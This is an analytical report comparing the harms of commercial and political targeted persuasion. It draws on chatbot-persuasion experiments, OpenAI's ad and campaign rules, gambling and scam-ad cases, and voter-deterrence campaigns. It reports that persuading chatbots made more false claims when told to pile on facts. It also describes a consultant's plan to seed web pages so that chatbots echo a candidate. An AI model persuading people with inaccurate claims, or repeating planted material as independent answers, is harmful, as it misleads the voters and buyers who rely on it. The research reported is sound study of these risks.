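The political experiments measure opinions instead of choices. For *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) asked Americans in August 2025 whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower fees that state colleges charge local residents. Beforehand, some people watched an unrelated video, some watched a real campaign ad lasting 30 to 60 seconds, and some talked to a chatbot that argued for the policy. The ad raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3.

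The chatbots also increased opposition to a $15 minimum wage, by 13.6 points. The ad failed to play because of a technical fault, so Chen and colleagues estimated its effect at 5.9 points by taking a result from an earlier study and adjusting it for differences between the two groups of people. This makes the comparison less reliable than the one for immigration.

Even there, the chatbot had more time. It wrote 614 words in a typical conversation, which take about three minutes to read, while the ad lasted less than one minute, so the ad may have had more effect per minute. Everyone also gave their opinion on the policy straight afterwards and, as with the earlier video ads, an opinion on a policy is much easier to change than a vote.

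Chen and colleagues ran a second study in November 2025 with newer models and 6,157 people, this time without an ad. Each chatbot argued against the person's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The margins of error are wide, but Claude also came first and Grok last in the August study. The models almost never refused to argue against the person's view, though Claude declined once and presented both sides instead.

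People are harder to persuade about candidates than about policies. In an experiment published in Nature in December 2025, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues asked more than 2,000 Americans to rate their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, then had them talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the chatbot supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes, about four times the effect of a typical ad. Rand told Scientific American that a shift of a couple of points was "not a huge effect". The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the result would hold in a real campaign, as Nature Asia notes.

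*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 76,977 adults in Britain talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, so it lasted much longer than the effects of most campaign contact.

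Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. Smaller American studies, reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. The British experiments are the better guide because they were larger, but like all the others, they relied on paid participants. Their conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran them, doubt that many people would choose to spend that long arguing about politics with a machine.

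### How much personalisation adds

People who fear political targeting usually assume that a message works better when it is written for the person reading it. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling some chatbots what the person thought about the issue and why. They also trained some models on other people's ages, genders, parties and ideologies. Personalization had the smallest effect of all the methods that reliably made the chatbots more persuasive.

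| Change to the chatbot | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Information about the person | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of many draft replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The last two rows concern post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from its main body of text. For the draft replies, the researchers trained a second model on earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 drafts at every turn. This made a small open model, one that anyone can download, about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. The same method added much less to the persuasiveness of the commercial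 models, which already had extensive post-training.

Facts seemed to persuade through sheer number. Models told to use evidence made more checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. They also made more mistakes. The newer GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when told to use information and in 78% otherwise. The errors don't appear to have caused the persuasion, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to use evidence. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*, describes the same pattern in the Nature experiment, where the chatbots relied more on large quantities of facts, some of them false, than on tailoring.

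Chen and colleagues found that the same instruction about facts helped Claude and Grok but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 points to 11.0, so whether the advice to use plenty of facts works may depend on the model. But the finding about personalisation fits the earlier experiment with video ads, in which one trait was as useful as four.

Evidence from commercial ads is similar, though thinner. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between product ads written by AI and by human experts. When both ads were tailored to the viewer's personality, people split almost evenly, 51% to 49%. When both used general appeals, such as an expert's endorsement or limited stock, people preferred the AI's ads by 59% to 41%. Preferring an ad need not lead to a purchase, however. An earlier paper by Sandra Matz and others, *The potential of generative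 AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, did find that AI messages worked better when they matched the reader. But in one of its studies, people whose politics were one standard deviation more liberal gave only about $2 more, out of $100, to a politician who used liberal messages instead of conservative ones.

Tailoring may matter more in selling than in campaigning, because customers supply some of the information themselves. In the bookshop experiment, linking a sponsored book to the reader's tastes was one of the three tactics most strongly associated with success, and the chatbot learned those tastes by asking, so it needed no customer list. A person who tells a chatbot that money worries keep them awake has told it more than most data brokers could, so limits on bought data protect people less against chatbots than against ordinary targeted ads.

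These results suggest that a campaign trying to change minds through conversation should care more about the model and its instructions than about the voter file, though it would still need the file to decide whom to approach.

### Why a book is easier to sell than a candidate

The chatbots raised sponsored choices by 39 points in the bookshop and moved Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. The first figure counts people who made a different choice and the second is the average distance people moved along a scale, so the tenfold gap doesn't show that chatbots are ten times as dangerous in commercial hands.

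For example, suppose a reader would rate five unfamiliar books at 70, 69, 69, 68 and 68 out of 100. A chatbot that adds three points to any one of them makes it the reader's first choice. Now suppose that 1,000 Trump voters rate their preference on a scale from 0 (certain to vote for Trump) to 100 (certain to vote for Harris), with 900 of them below 40 and the other 100 spread evenly between 40 and 50. Moving everyone up by 3.9 points, a larger push, would take only 39 of them past the midpoint and change about 4% of the votes.

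The readers had little reason to resist. They were choosing, at no cost to themselves, from books that many of them had probably never heard of, and the chatbot supplied nearly everything they knew about the books. It searched the catalogue five titles at a time, and the researchers had asked people not to look the books up elsewhere. Most voters in a presidential race, by contrast, have supported the same party for years, and they hear from the other side whether they want to or not.

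People are therefore easy to persuade when they haven't made up their minds, which happens in politics too. Opinions on policies shifted by 9.4 points in Britain, more than twice as far as Trump voters shifted towards Harris, though the countries and the models differed. A voter choosing between unknown candidates for a county court may be nearly as open to suggestion as the book buyers. Customers can be loyal too, and someone who has bought the same make of phone for ten years may be nearly as stubborn as a partisan. A fairer test would have the same chatbot sell something people already feel loyal to and campaign in a race they know nothing about.

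The damage depends on what people are choosing. Salvi and colleagues tested one kind of product in one shopping session, and say their results may not apply to expensive purchases or financial products. If a chatbot could steer borrowers towards an overpriced loan half as well as it steered readers towards a novel, the harm would be serious, though people might take more care over a loan. Salvi and colleagues also point out that they chose the sponsored books at random, whereas a real advertiser would promote products to the people most likely to want them. That would probably increase sales, but more customers would also get something they liked.

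Companies have released newer models since all these experiments, but newer models aren't automatically more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 persuaded people less than a version of GPT-4o that was probably much smaller, because post-training mattered more than size. Still, Chen and colleagues found that models from 2025 beat a campaign ad that an older model had only matched, so the figures here are more likely to understate than to exaggerate what a current model could do if someone told it to persuade.

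### What OpenAI lets sellers and campaigns do

The companies that run the models partly decide whether anyone may tell a chatbot to do this. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began showing ads early in 2026. The ads appear on the free and low-cost versions, and *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines their audience. By October more than 100,000 advertisers had used the ads, which by then ran in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) explains that a language model works out what the person wants from several turns of the conversation and then runs an auction.

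In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads don't change ChatGPT's answers and says that advertisers cannot see people's chats. If it keeps the first promise, these ads most resemble the promotion seen by the bookshop group whose chatbot listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally. That promotion had little effect.

A newer product comes closer to the persuading chatbots. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* that it was testing "Sponsored Agents", which let someone who clicks an ad talk to an agent sponsored by a business. Choi (2026) reports on the Korean news site iNews24 that OpenAI labels these conversations as ads and keeps them apart from ChatGPT's own answers. The bookshop experiment gives little reason to rely on labels. But people who click through to a company's agent have chosen to talk to a seller, whereas readers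 in the experiment who were given a chatbot had to use it to pick a book, even if they had been warned that it would promote some titles.

Political advertisers cannot use any of this. OpenAI's *Ad policies*, updated in November 2026, ban ads for or against candidates, parties, public policies and positions on contested social issues, as well as ads that encourage or discourage voting. OpenAI also keeps all ads away from conversations that involve political persuasion. Government bodies may not advertise at all, even with public service announcements, so a health department cannot advertise vaccinations on ChatGPT, although an approved American hospital may advertise its services.

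OpenAI also limits commercial ads. It refuses ads for gambling, alcohol, tobacco and debt settlement, and allows ads for personal loans and credit cards only from financial companies it has approved. So the casino that could use a lookalike audience to find heavy gamblers on another platform cannot advertise to them through OpenAI. The company also keeps ads out of conversations about grief, loneliness or serious financial hardship. That depends on software recognising sensitive conversations, and NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* questions whether a chatbot can do so reliably across billions of personal questions.

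OpenAI has already loosened its commercial limits. In April 2026, a month after publishing its rules, it stopped automatically blocking ads from conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, and by August it was accepting ads for legal services in the United States. Its record of changes lists no loosening of its limits on politics.

Campaigns face separate rules on how they use the models. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* let a campaign use ChatGPT to summarise polls, plan events or help draft a speech that a person will deliver. They forbid the campaign to use it to produce messages at scale, decide which voter should get which message, or run a chatbot that talks to the public. A bicycle shop may therefore be able to sponsor an agent that discusses bicycles with anyone who clicks, but a candidate for mayor is not allowed to build one that discusses bus fares with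 voters.

OpenAI gives different reasons for the two policies. It says its advertising rules protect users' trust and give advertisers a suitable setting, which includes keeping their ads away from content that could embarrass them. These reasons are as much commercial as moral, and they don't depend on political ads doing more damage than commercial ones. It says its campaign rules are meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

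The second reason would apply equally to shopping, since most of the readers whom the chatbot steered without a warning failed to notice, so shoppers need time to adapt too. The better defence of treating the two differently is that OpenAI has kept out many of the products for which steering would hurt people most, and that misled voters cannot undo an election as shoppers can return a purchase. The rule against tailored messages targets the technique that added least in the experiments, while the rule against public chatbots covers the one that worked best. Neither rule binds a campaign that downloads an open model and trains it, which Hackenburg and colleagues showed can be enough to match a leading commercial model.

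Campaigns can also influence chatbots without buying ads or breaking OpenAI's rules on campaign messages. About a quarter of eligible American voters have asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote, according to *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. In a presentation for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts, a consulting firm proposed creating hundreds of web pages for chatbots to find, paying for placements on sites that chatbots often cite, and adjusting the material until the chatbots' answers matched his platform. Reuters did not establish whether his campaign adopted the plan.

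Businesses do the same to get their products recommended. In both cases the person asking sees what looks like an independent answer, with no "Sponsored" label, because nobody has paid the chatbot's owner. Voters have one advantage over the targets of a dark ad, because Minogue's opponent can put the same questions to the same chatbots and, if the answers unfairly favour Minogue, say so before election day.

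## Documented harms, and who bore them

Experiments that measure average effects reveal little about the people ads hurt most. Lawsuits, leaked documents and regulators' investigations reveal more. Two commercial cases, a bookmaker's treatment of one gambler and the fraudulent ads on Meta's platforms, involve traceable sums of money. In two political cases, campaigns allegedly tried to persuade people of a particular race not to vote, and the damage is much harder to establish.

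### A gambler and his bookmaker

A man anonymised by the English courts as RTM gambled with the online bookmaker Sky Betting and Gaming for nearly a decade and lost more than £45,000, according to *Why clear consent and legitimate interest is vital when processing personal data*, an article by the law firm Hamlins. His lawsuit covers only about two of those years, from 2017 to around the end of 2018, because legal time limits ruled out earlier claims, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025) explains. If he lost money at a steady rate, roughly £10,000 of the total falls within that period.

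As he recovered, RTM used his legal right to see the data that Sky Betting held on him. Computer Weekly's *High Court* reports evidence that the company kept around 500 facts about the behaviour of each customer it tracked and updated them in real time. Its marketing team used customers' responses to promotions to plan the next ones. RTM said he received marketing emails twice a day on average.

The company's models rated him a "high-value" customer. The company also had a system for withholding marketing from customers at risk, but its financial thresholds were too high for a man of his modest means to reach, even when he was betting all the money he could get. The company's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might also be the ones gambling was harming most. A company can target such customers without intending to. In 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office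 (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, reprimanded the company for processing customers' data through advertising cookies without consent, but found no evidence that it had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers.

In January 2025 the High Court ruled that Sky Betting had acted unlawfully. British law requires consent for tracking cookies and marketing emails, and the judge decided that RTM, a compulsive gambler, had not validly given it. He had clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner. According to the company's records, in April 2018 he also ticked four boxes confirming that he had read and accepted its new terms and privacy notice. The judge believed his evidence that he had given none of this any thought, and concluded that his gambling compulsion had left him unable to choose freely enough for his consent to be valid.

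The Court of Appeal overturned her ruling in April 2026 (*RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor*). It held that consent depends on what customers do, typically ticking a box, and on whether the company gave them a free choice and clear information. What a customer was thinking is irrelevant, and so is any vulnerability that impaired the choice. Sky Betting and the ICO had both conceded that a gambling problem might matter if the company knew or should have known about it, but the court disagreed. A bookmaker can therefore rely on a customer's consent to marketing even if it knows he is an addict, although gambling regulations or the legal duty to use data fairly may stop it from sending any.

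The judges also held that the trial judge was not entitled to find that Sky Betting had used cookies to send RTM personalised marketing (court summary, *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd*, 2026). Sky Betting's owner called the decision very important for the wider industry (SBC News, *Sky Betting and Gaming data consent case to return to High Court*, 2026). In September 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear part of RTM's appeal (UK Supreme Court, *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)*, 2026).

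No court has decided whether the marketing made RTM lose more than he would have lost anyway, because the trial judge dealt with liability first and left compensation for later. RTM activated an account in April 2017, but the company sent him no direct marketing until 28 July, so a court could compare his betting before and after that day. Heavier betting afterwards would support his case, but a worsening addiction could produce the same pattern. The company also recorded a change in his marketing preferences just before the emails began, so he may have asked for them when he already wanted to bet more.

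Even a much larger loss doesn't guarantee compensation. Lee Gibson lost more than £1.4 million with the bookmaker Betfair and argued that it should have stopped him. The Court of Appeal dismissed his case in December 2025, according to New Law Journal's *Test case on duty of care owed to problem gamblers fails* (2025). Regulators have had more success than individual gamblers, but their fines don't pay gamblers back. In 2022 the Gambling Commission fined Sky Betting £1.17 million for sending promotional emails to customers who had formally asked to be shut out of gambling, according to Insurance Journal's *Sky Betting Illegally Collected Gambler's Data, Court Rules* (2025).

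### Fraudulent ads on Meta's platforms

RTM's bookmaker was a licensed business selling a legal product, but many advertisers on Facebook and Instagram are fraudsters with nothing to sell. In November and December 2025 Reuters published a series of articles based on internal Meta documents, now collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. One document from December 2024 contained an estimate that Meta's platforms showed users 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud, or around four for each of the roughly 3.5 billion people who use its apps daily. Meta was earning about $7 billion a year from these ads. A broader projection, which also covered illegal casinos and banned goods, came to $16 billion, or 10% of its revenue for 2024.

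The ads offer fake investments, goods that never arrive and useless medical products, and some impersonate celebrities or politicians. The fraudster doesn't need a list of gullible people. According to the documents, users who click on one scam ad are likely to see more, because the delivery algorithm treats the click as a sign of interest.

Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud. Meta bans an advertiser only if that estimate is at least 95%, and charges suspected fraudsters below that threshold more to win ad auctions. If the software accurately rates 100 advertisers at 90%, about 90 of them are fraudsters, and all 100 can keep running ads at the higher price.

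A Reuters reporter tested the controls by placing ads that promised a return of 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. The ads reached over 20,000 people. Dozens asked about the offer, and a real fraudster would have needed only a few of them to pay.

Meta replied that the 10% figure was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it included many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected one. It said it had cut user reports of scam ads by 58% in 18 months and removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025, and that charging suspected scam advertisers more had reduced scams further. All these figures measure ads, reports or revenue, not the number of victims.

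Meta's experience with advertisers based in China suggests that much of the harm is avoidable. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's ad revenue from China that came from scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Meta said the team was always meant to be temporary.

Meta's safety staff estimated in May 2025 that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States. A British regulator linked Meta's platforms to 54% of losses from payment scams in 2023. Both figures probably include scams that began with an ordinary post or message rather than an ad. In one case Reuters describes, a former Canadian army officer lost C$40,000 to a scammer using a friend's hacked account, with no ad involved.

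The clearest loss from ads occurred in an American case. Facebook and Instagram ads led people into WhatsApp groups, where supposed investment advisers persuaded them to buy shares at greatly inflated prices. The FBI seized $214 million from the promoters, and prosecutors charged seven people, who were still at large when Reuters reported the case in December 2025. The seizure gives some victims a chance of getting money back, which is unusual when the thieves are abroad.

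Governments are now pursuing Meta itself. Rhode Island sued it in October 2026, alleging that it profited from scam ads and helped to create them, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*. On 3 December, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced preliminary findings that millions of deceptive ads had appeared billions of times in the European Union and that Meta had failed to assess or reduce the risk properly. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of annual worldwide turnover, or more than $12 billion based on 2025 revenue. Meta rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million scam ads in the past year, according to Oman Observer's *Meta ordered to protect users From AI scams on Instagram, Facebook* (2026).

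Any count of the harm from commercial targeting has to include fraud by criminals posing as businesses, just as any count of the harm from political targeting has to include the Russian accounts that posed as American campaigners in 2016. A fake investment adviser reaches people as a commercial advertiser, using the same service the platform sells to a bicycle shop. Such fraud is still weak evidence about how ordinary companies behave.

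### A group called "Deterrence"

In September 2020 Channel 4 News, a British television programme, reported that it had obtained a database used by Donald Trump's digital team in 2016, with records on almost 200 million Americans. Software had sorted voters in 16 closely contested states into eight groups so that the campaign could aim different ads at each. The campaign's chief data scientist had publicly described one group, labelled "Deterrence", as people the campaign hoped would not vote. The group included 3.5 million Black Americans. In Georgia, where about a third of the population is Black, Black people made up 61% of the group.

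Shortly before the 2016 US presidential election, a senior official in Donald Trump's campaign told Bloomberg Businessweek that the campaign was running three "voter suppression operations", one of them aimed at African Americans. The campaign planned to run an animated Facebook ad reminding Black voters that Hillary Clinton had used the phrase "super-predators" about young criminals in 1996. It was to be a dark ad, visible only to the people it targeted.

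Brad Parscale, the campaign's digital director, told the American broadcaster PBS that he was nearly 100% sure it had run no ads targeting African Americans. But Channel 4 News presented a document from Cambridge Analytica, which worked for the campaign, recording $55,000 spent on showing the "predators" video to African Americans in Georgia. At the price per showing that Allcott and colleagues found for 2020, that sum would buy about two million showings.

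There is strong evidence that the campaign classified voters in this way, and some evidence that it acted on the classification. Nobody outside the campaign and Facebook can say how many people in the group saw which ads, because Facebook did not open its public archive of political ads until 2018.

Black turnout fell from 66.6% in 2012 to 59.6% in 2016, according to the Pew Research Center's analysis of census data. That fall is far too large to blame on the ads alone. Barack Obama was no longer on the ballot, and turnout had been at a record high when he was. A more realistic guess comes from Acronym's experiment, which estimated a 0.3-point fall in turnout among people leaning towards Trump. If the Deterrence ads had the same effect on all 3.5 million people, about 10,500 fewer would have voted, spread over 16 states. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which decided the election,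 by a combined 78,000 votes or so.

The case against the campaign doesn't depend on that number. Targeting people partly by race in the hope that they won't vote is wrong even if they all vote. A defender of the campaign could answer that Clinton did use the phrase, that voters were entitled to know it, and that campaigns have always tried to dampen enthusiasm for their rivals. These are reasonable arguments for running the ad, but they do little to justify hiding it from the candidate it attacked.

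Wittman's argument that fooling a minority does no harm also fails here. A campaign that keeps a minority from voting takes away power those voters already had, and politicians then have less reason to listen to them, whoever wins.

### What the regulator found at Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica became notorious in 2018 for allegedly misusing data on 87 million people, mostly Americans, according to Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica Not Involved In Brexit Vote, Watchdog Concludes*. Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic, had gathered data from Facebook through an app and passed it on. The company's leaders told clients and journalists that they could use such data to predict personalities and change behaviour.

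The ICO investigated for three years, examining 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents, and sent its conclusions to Parliament in October 2020. The ICO (2020) found that Cambridge Analytica had bought huge amounts of commercially available data, over 130 billion data points by one estimate, and combined it with what Kogan supplied. The company had built its models mainly with "off the shelf" tools, and some of its staff were worried about its leaders' public statements about its influence. ITPro's *Cambridge Analytica models were exaggerated and ineffective, ICO claims* reports that the regulator considered the models exaggerated and probably inaccurate.

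The ICO also concluded that the company had taken no part in the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party. But it criticised the company's poor handling of data, found copies scattered across private Gmail accounts and servers, and said that it would probably have taken further action if the company had not closed. Some people nevertheless read the Brexit finding as an acquittal. One example is the International Institute of Communications' *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020), whose headline is wrong. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) objected that the ICO's document was a letter of limited scope, and that informed critics had never accused the company of running a Brexit campaign.

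The investigation also had gaps. Several senior figures refused to be interviewed, and some of the seized devices were encrypted or damaged. At a later UK parliamentary hearing, an MP pressed the commissioner on material that Brittany Kaiser, a former executive, had published after the letter.

Even so, the findings make it unlikely that Cambridge Analytica moved many votes by exploiting personalities, and they fit the experiments in which detailed profiles added little. They are less reassuring about efforts to deter people from voting, because a campaign can get a list of Black voters in Georgia without a psychological model, since the state asks for people's race when they register to vote.

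Facebook paid £500,000 in Britain over the data scandal, and American regulators fined it $5 billion. SCL Elections, Cambridge Analytica's sister company, was fined £18,000 for ignoring an ICO order to give David Carroll, an American academic, the data it held on him. Carroll never got all of it. RTM's lawsuit began with the kind of disclosure that Carroll was refused. No voter has received compensation for being influenced.

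### "Do So"

The most alarming account of voter deterrence comes from a sales presentation by Alexander Nix, the head of Cambridge Analytica, shown in the 2019 documentary *The Great Hack*. Nix described work that the company's parent group, SCL, had done for the 2010 election in Trinidad and Tobago, where one main party draws most of its support from people of African descent and the other from people of Indian descent. He said that SCL worked for the Indian side and set out to make young people apathetic.

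Supporters of the campaign, called "Do So", crossed their arms as a sign of resistance to politics and voting, and spread the gesture through graffiti, posters and home-made videos. It looked like a youth movement and had no visible connection to a party. According to the pitch, SCL expected young people of African descent to stay at home and those of Indian descent to vote because their parents told them to. Nix claimed that this produced a turnout gap of about 40% among people aged 18 to 35 and swung the result by about six points, which was all his client needed in a very close race.

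The coalition that included the Indian-backed party won 29 of the 41 seats and beat the governing party by about 20 points in the popular vote, so it would have won without a six-point swing. Overall turnout rose from about 66% in 2007 to about 69%. Turnout among young people of African descent could still have fallen, but the public results aren't broken down by age and ethnicity. Many Trinidadians trace the gesture to Percy Villafana, an elderly man who crossed his arms to keep the prime minister out of his yard during the campaign, so SCL may have borrowed a popular protest and later taken credit for it.

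Nix was trying to win business, and the ICO found that his staff had doubts, so there is reason to distrust his numbers. The pitch is better evidence of what SCL was willing to do. It is weak evidence about targeted advertising as such, because Nix described choosing a group by age and ethnicity, without the individual data that an online campaign would use. Like the Deterrence ads, though, the campaign he described involved concealment. Young people who crossed their arms couldn't weigh the motives of a party they didn't know was behind the slogan.

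In 2020 Nix accepted a seven-year ban from running British companies. The Insolvency Service, the government agency that secured the ban, said his companies had marketed unethical services, including campaigns to discourage people from voting. The agency punished him for offering these services and did not have to show that any voter had stayed home.

### Why the commercial losses are easier to prove

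| Case | People harmed | Size of loss | Spillover cost | Chance of discovery | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky Betting | One claimant, and an unknown number of others | Over £45,000 in nearly a decade, of which marketing caused an unknown part | Debts and distress in the gambler's family | Fair, because customers can demand their data | Damages if he wins, or fines |
| Scam ads on Meta | Unknown, but certainly many | From a small purchase to life savings | Harm to the people and brands impersonated | High, but usually after the money has gone | Seized funds, refunds or fines |
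| "Deterrence" | 3.5 million Black voters labelled, with an unknown number put off | One vote each | A different government for everyone if the result changes | Low, and it took a leak four years later | None once the winner takes office |
| "Do So" | Unknown | One vote each | The same | Low, and it took a film nine years later | None for voters, though Nix received a ban |

The commercial rows are easier to fill in because the harm is a sum of money lost by one person. A victim of a fake investment has a bank statement showing the date and amount. She can take it to her bank, the police or a court, and all of them know that putting things right means returning the money. RTM has a record of every bet, but his case is still unresolved because the hardest part is showing that the marketing caused the bets, which is difficult even with perfect records.

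A voter who stayed at home in 2016 has almost no such evidence or remedy. She probably doesn't know that a campaign put her in a group called Deterrence, and she may believe she stayed at home because neither candidate appealed to her. Even if she found out, she couldn't show that the ad made the difference, and no court could give her the vote back. If the result changed, most of the loss would fall on millions of other people, who would have no financial record of it either.

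Researchers can't easily fill the gap. Suppose hostile ads lower turnout from 60% to 59.5%. To have a good chance of detecting that, an experiment would need about 150,000 people who might see the ads and another 150,000 from whom the campaign withheld them at random. The campaign would have to agree to this before the election, so it is too late to run the experiment for 2016.

A lack of proven harm does not show that targeted political advertising is safe, though. If turnout fell by half a percentage point among 500,000 of a candidate's supporters in one state, the candidate would lose 2,500 votes. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

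Missing proof is not evidence of harm either, and the figures Nix used in his sales pitches are no substitute for it, since experiments suggest far smaller effects than he claimed. Some commercial harm also goes unrecorded. RTM learned how Sky Betting had profiled him only because he asked, and he told the court that he was astounded by the scale of the profiling. Other customers given the same label by the company's models may still think that their offers arrived by chance.

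## Profit, votes and the public good as motives

Sky Betting earned more when RTM lost more, but a bicycle shop usually earns more when its customers like their bicycles. Both companies want a profit, so the profit motive alone doesn't explain why one is more dangerous to the people it advertises to. Similarly, wanting votes or fewer deaths doesn't explain why one party or health department is more dangerous than another. In all these cases, the danger may depend on whether the advertiser gains by serving the person it persuades.

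### When honesty pays a company

Suppose 100 people visit the bicycle shop after seeing its ad. If the ad is honest, 20 of them buy a bicycle, and if it exaggerates, 25 do. The shop makes $100 on each bicycle and another $60 on repairs and accessories from each buyer who comes back. With the honest ad, all 20 buyers come back and the shop makes $3,200. With the exaggerated ad, it makes $4,000 if nobody notices the exaggeration, but only $2,500 if all 25 buyers notice and never return. The shop makes less with the exaggerated ad than with the honest one once 14 of the 25 buyers notice.

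Repeat business thus rewards honesty only if buyers can tell that they got a bad deal and can stop buying. Sports bettors often can't do either. According to Stanford IFDM's policy brief *The rise of sports betting* (2026), bettors expect to break even but lose 7.5 cents of every dollar they stake. At that rate, someone who bets $50 a week would lose about $195 a year. Practice doesn't correct bettors' expectations, probably because a losing month looks like bad luck. Some bettors also struggle to cut down when they want to, and voluntary limits and reports of past losses do little to help them.

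### Trades that depend on heavy users

Earning most of the money from a few customers isn't in itself a sign of harm. A bicycle shop may rely on a few enthusiasts who spend thousands and enjoy every ride. People in business often assume that a fifth of customers bring in four-fifths of revenue, but online gambling is more concentrated than that. According to Vixio's *UK Study Affirms Online Gambling Dependence On High-Rollers*, a trade report on research by the economists David Forrest and Ian McHale, the top 10% of British online gamblers generate 79% of revenue, and the top 1%, who each staked more than £70,000 in a year, generate about 37%.

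Some of those big spenders may be rich people betting for fun. Wardle, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Is the economic model of gambling dependent on problem gambling?*, surveyed nearly 3,000 British people who regularly bet on sports to find out who the heavy users are. They scored each person on a standard questionnaire about gambling problems and added up what each had spent over three months. The public health researcher Rachel Volberg made a similar comparison for the whole of Connecticut. Fortune's *Americans are draining stock portfolios to shovel more money into sports betting* reports the overall result, and *Half Of Sports Betting Revenue Comes From Problem Gamblers* breaks it down by product.

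| Who | Share of people | Share of money |
|---|---|---|
| British sports bettors at moderate risk or with gambling problems | 14.1% of those surveyed | 43.5% of all their gambling spending |
| The same group, online casinos only | About a third of online casino players | Over 80% of online casino spending |
| Connecticut residents with gambling problems or at risk of them | About 7% of residents | 71% of legal gambling revenue |
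| Connecticut residents with severe problems, sports betting only | About 2% of residents | 51% of sports betting revenue |
| The same residents, lotteries only | About 2% of residents | 12.4% of lottery revenue |

The British bettors in the risk group spent nearly five times as much per head as the others. That figure relies on people's own recollections and counts the money they staked, not what they lost. A few very heavy spenders also affect it, although the pattern for online casinos held when Wardle and colleagues excluded them. People at "moderate risk" may not have come to any harm yet. Estimates from other places vary widely, from 15% of revenue in a 1999 American study to 65% in Puerto Rico. Operators could settle much of this with their own records, but when Britain's Gambling Commission asked for the figures, it kept the answers confidential.

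The lottery rows show that the problem is a company's dependence on customers at risk, not gambling itself. A lottery sells cheap tickets to many people and could lose its most troubled customers with little effect on its income. An online casino that turned away everyone at risk might lose most of its business to competitors that kept them. Forrest and McHale warn that strict limits on spending could threaten the survival of licensed operators. A kind-hearted manager at such a company would have to choose between protecting customers and keeping the company in business, a choice the owner of the bicycle shop seldom faces.

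Governments can have the same conflict. AIBM's *Sensible sports betting* (2026), an American policy paper, calls misaligned incentives the core problem, because both bookmakers and state governments gain in the short term when people lose more. The states are supposed to serve the public, but they also collect tax on the betting.

### What a candidate gains by telling the truth

A politician who wants a second term has a reason to govern well, much as a shop has a reason to keep its customers. Suppose a candidate for mayor has a 50% chance of winning with honest ads and, if she wins, a 60% chance of re-election. On average she would serve 0.8 terms, 0.5 from the first election and 0.3 from the second. A false promise about bus fares would raise her chance of winning to 55%, but disappointed voters would then cut her chance of re-election to 40%. Her average would fall to 0.77 terms, so she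 would do slightly better with honest ads.

The result depends on voters connecting the promise with what happened. If they can't tell whether the fares policy failed, her chance of re-election stays at 60%, and lying gives her an expected 0.88 terms. If the law allows only one term, lying gives her a 55% chance of winning instead of 50%, and only her conscience, or her party's concern for its next candidate, discourages her from lying. The polling-day deadline that Lock and Harris described adds to the temptation.

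A shop that misses a few sales earns slightly less, but a candidate who loses a single-winner election with 49% of the vote gets nothing. Candidates therefore have the strongest reason to mislead voters when a race is close, which is also when misleading them does the most damage.

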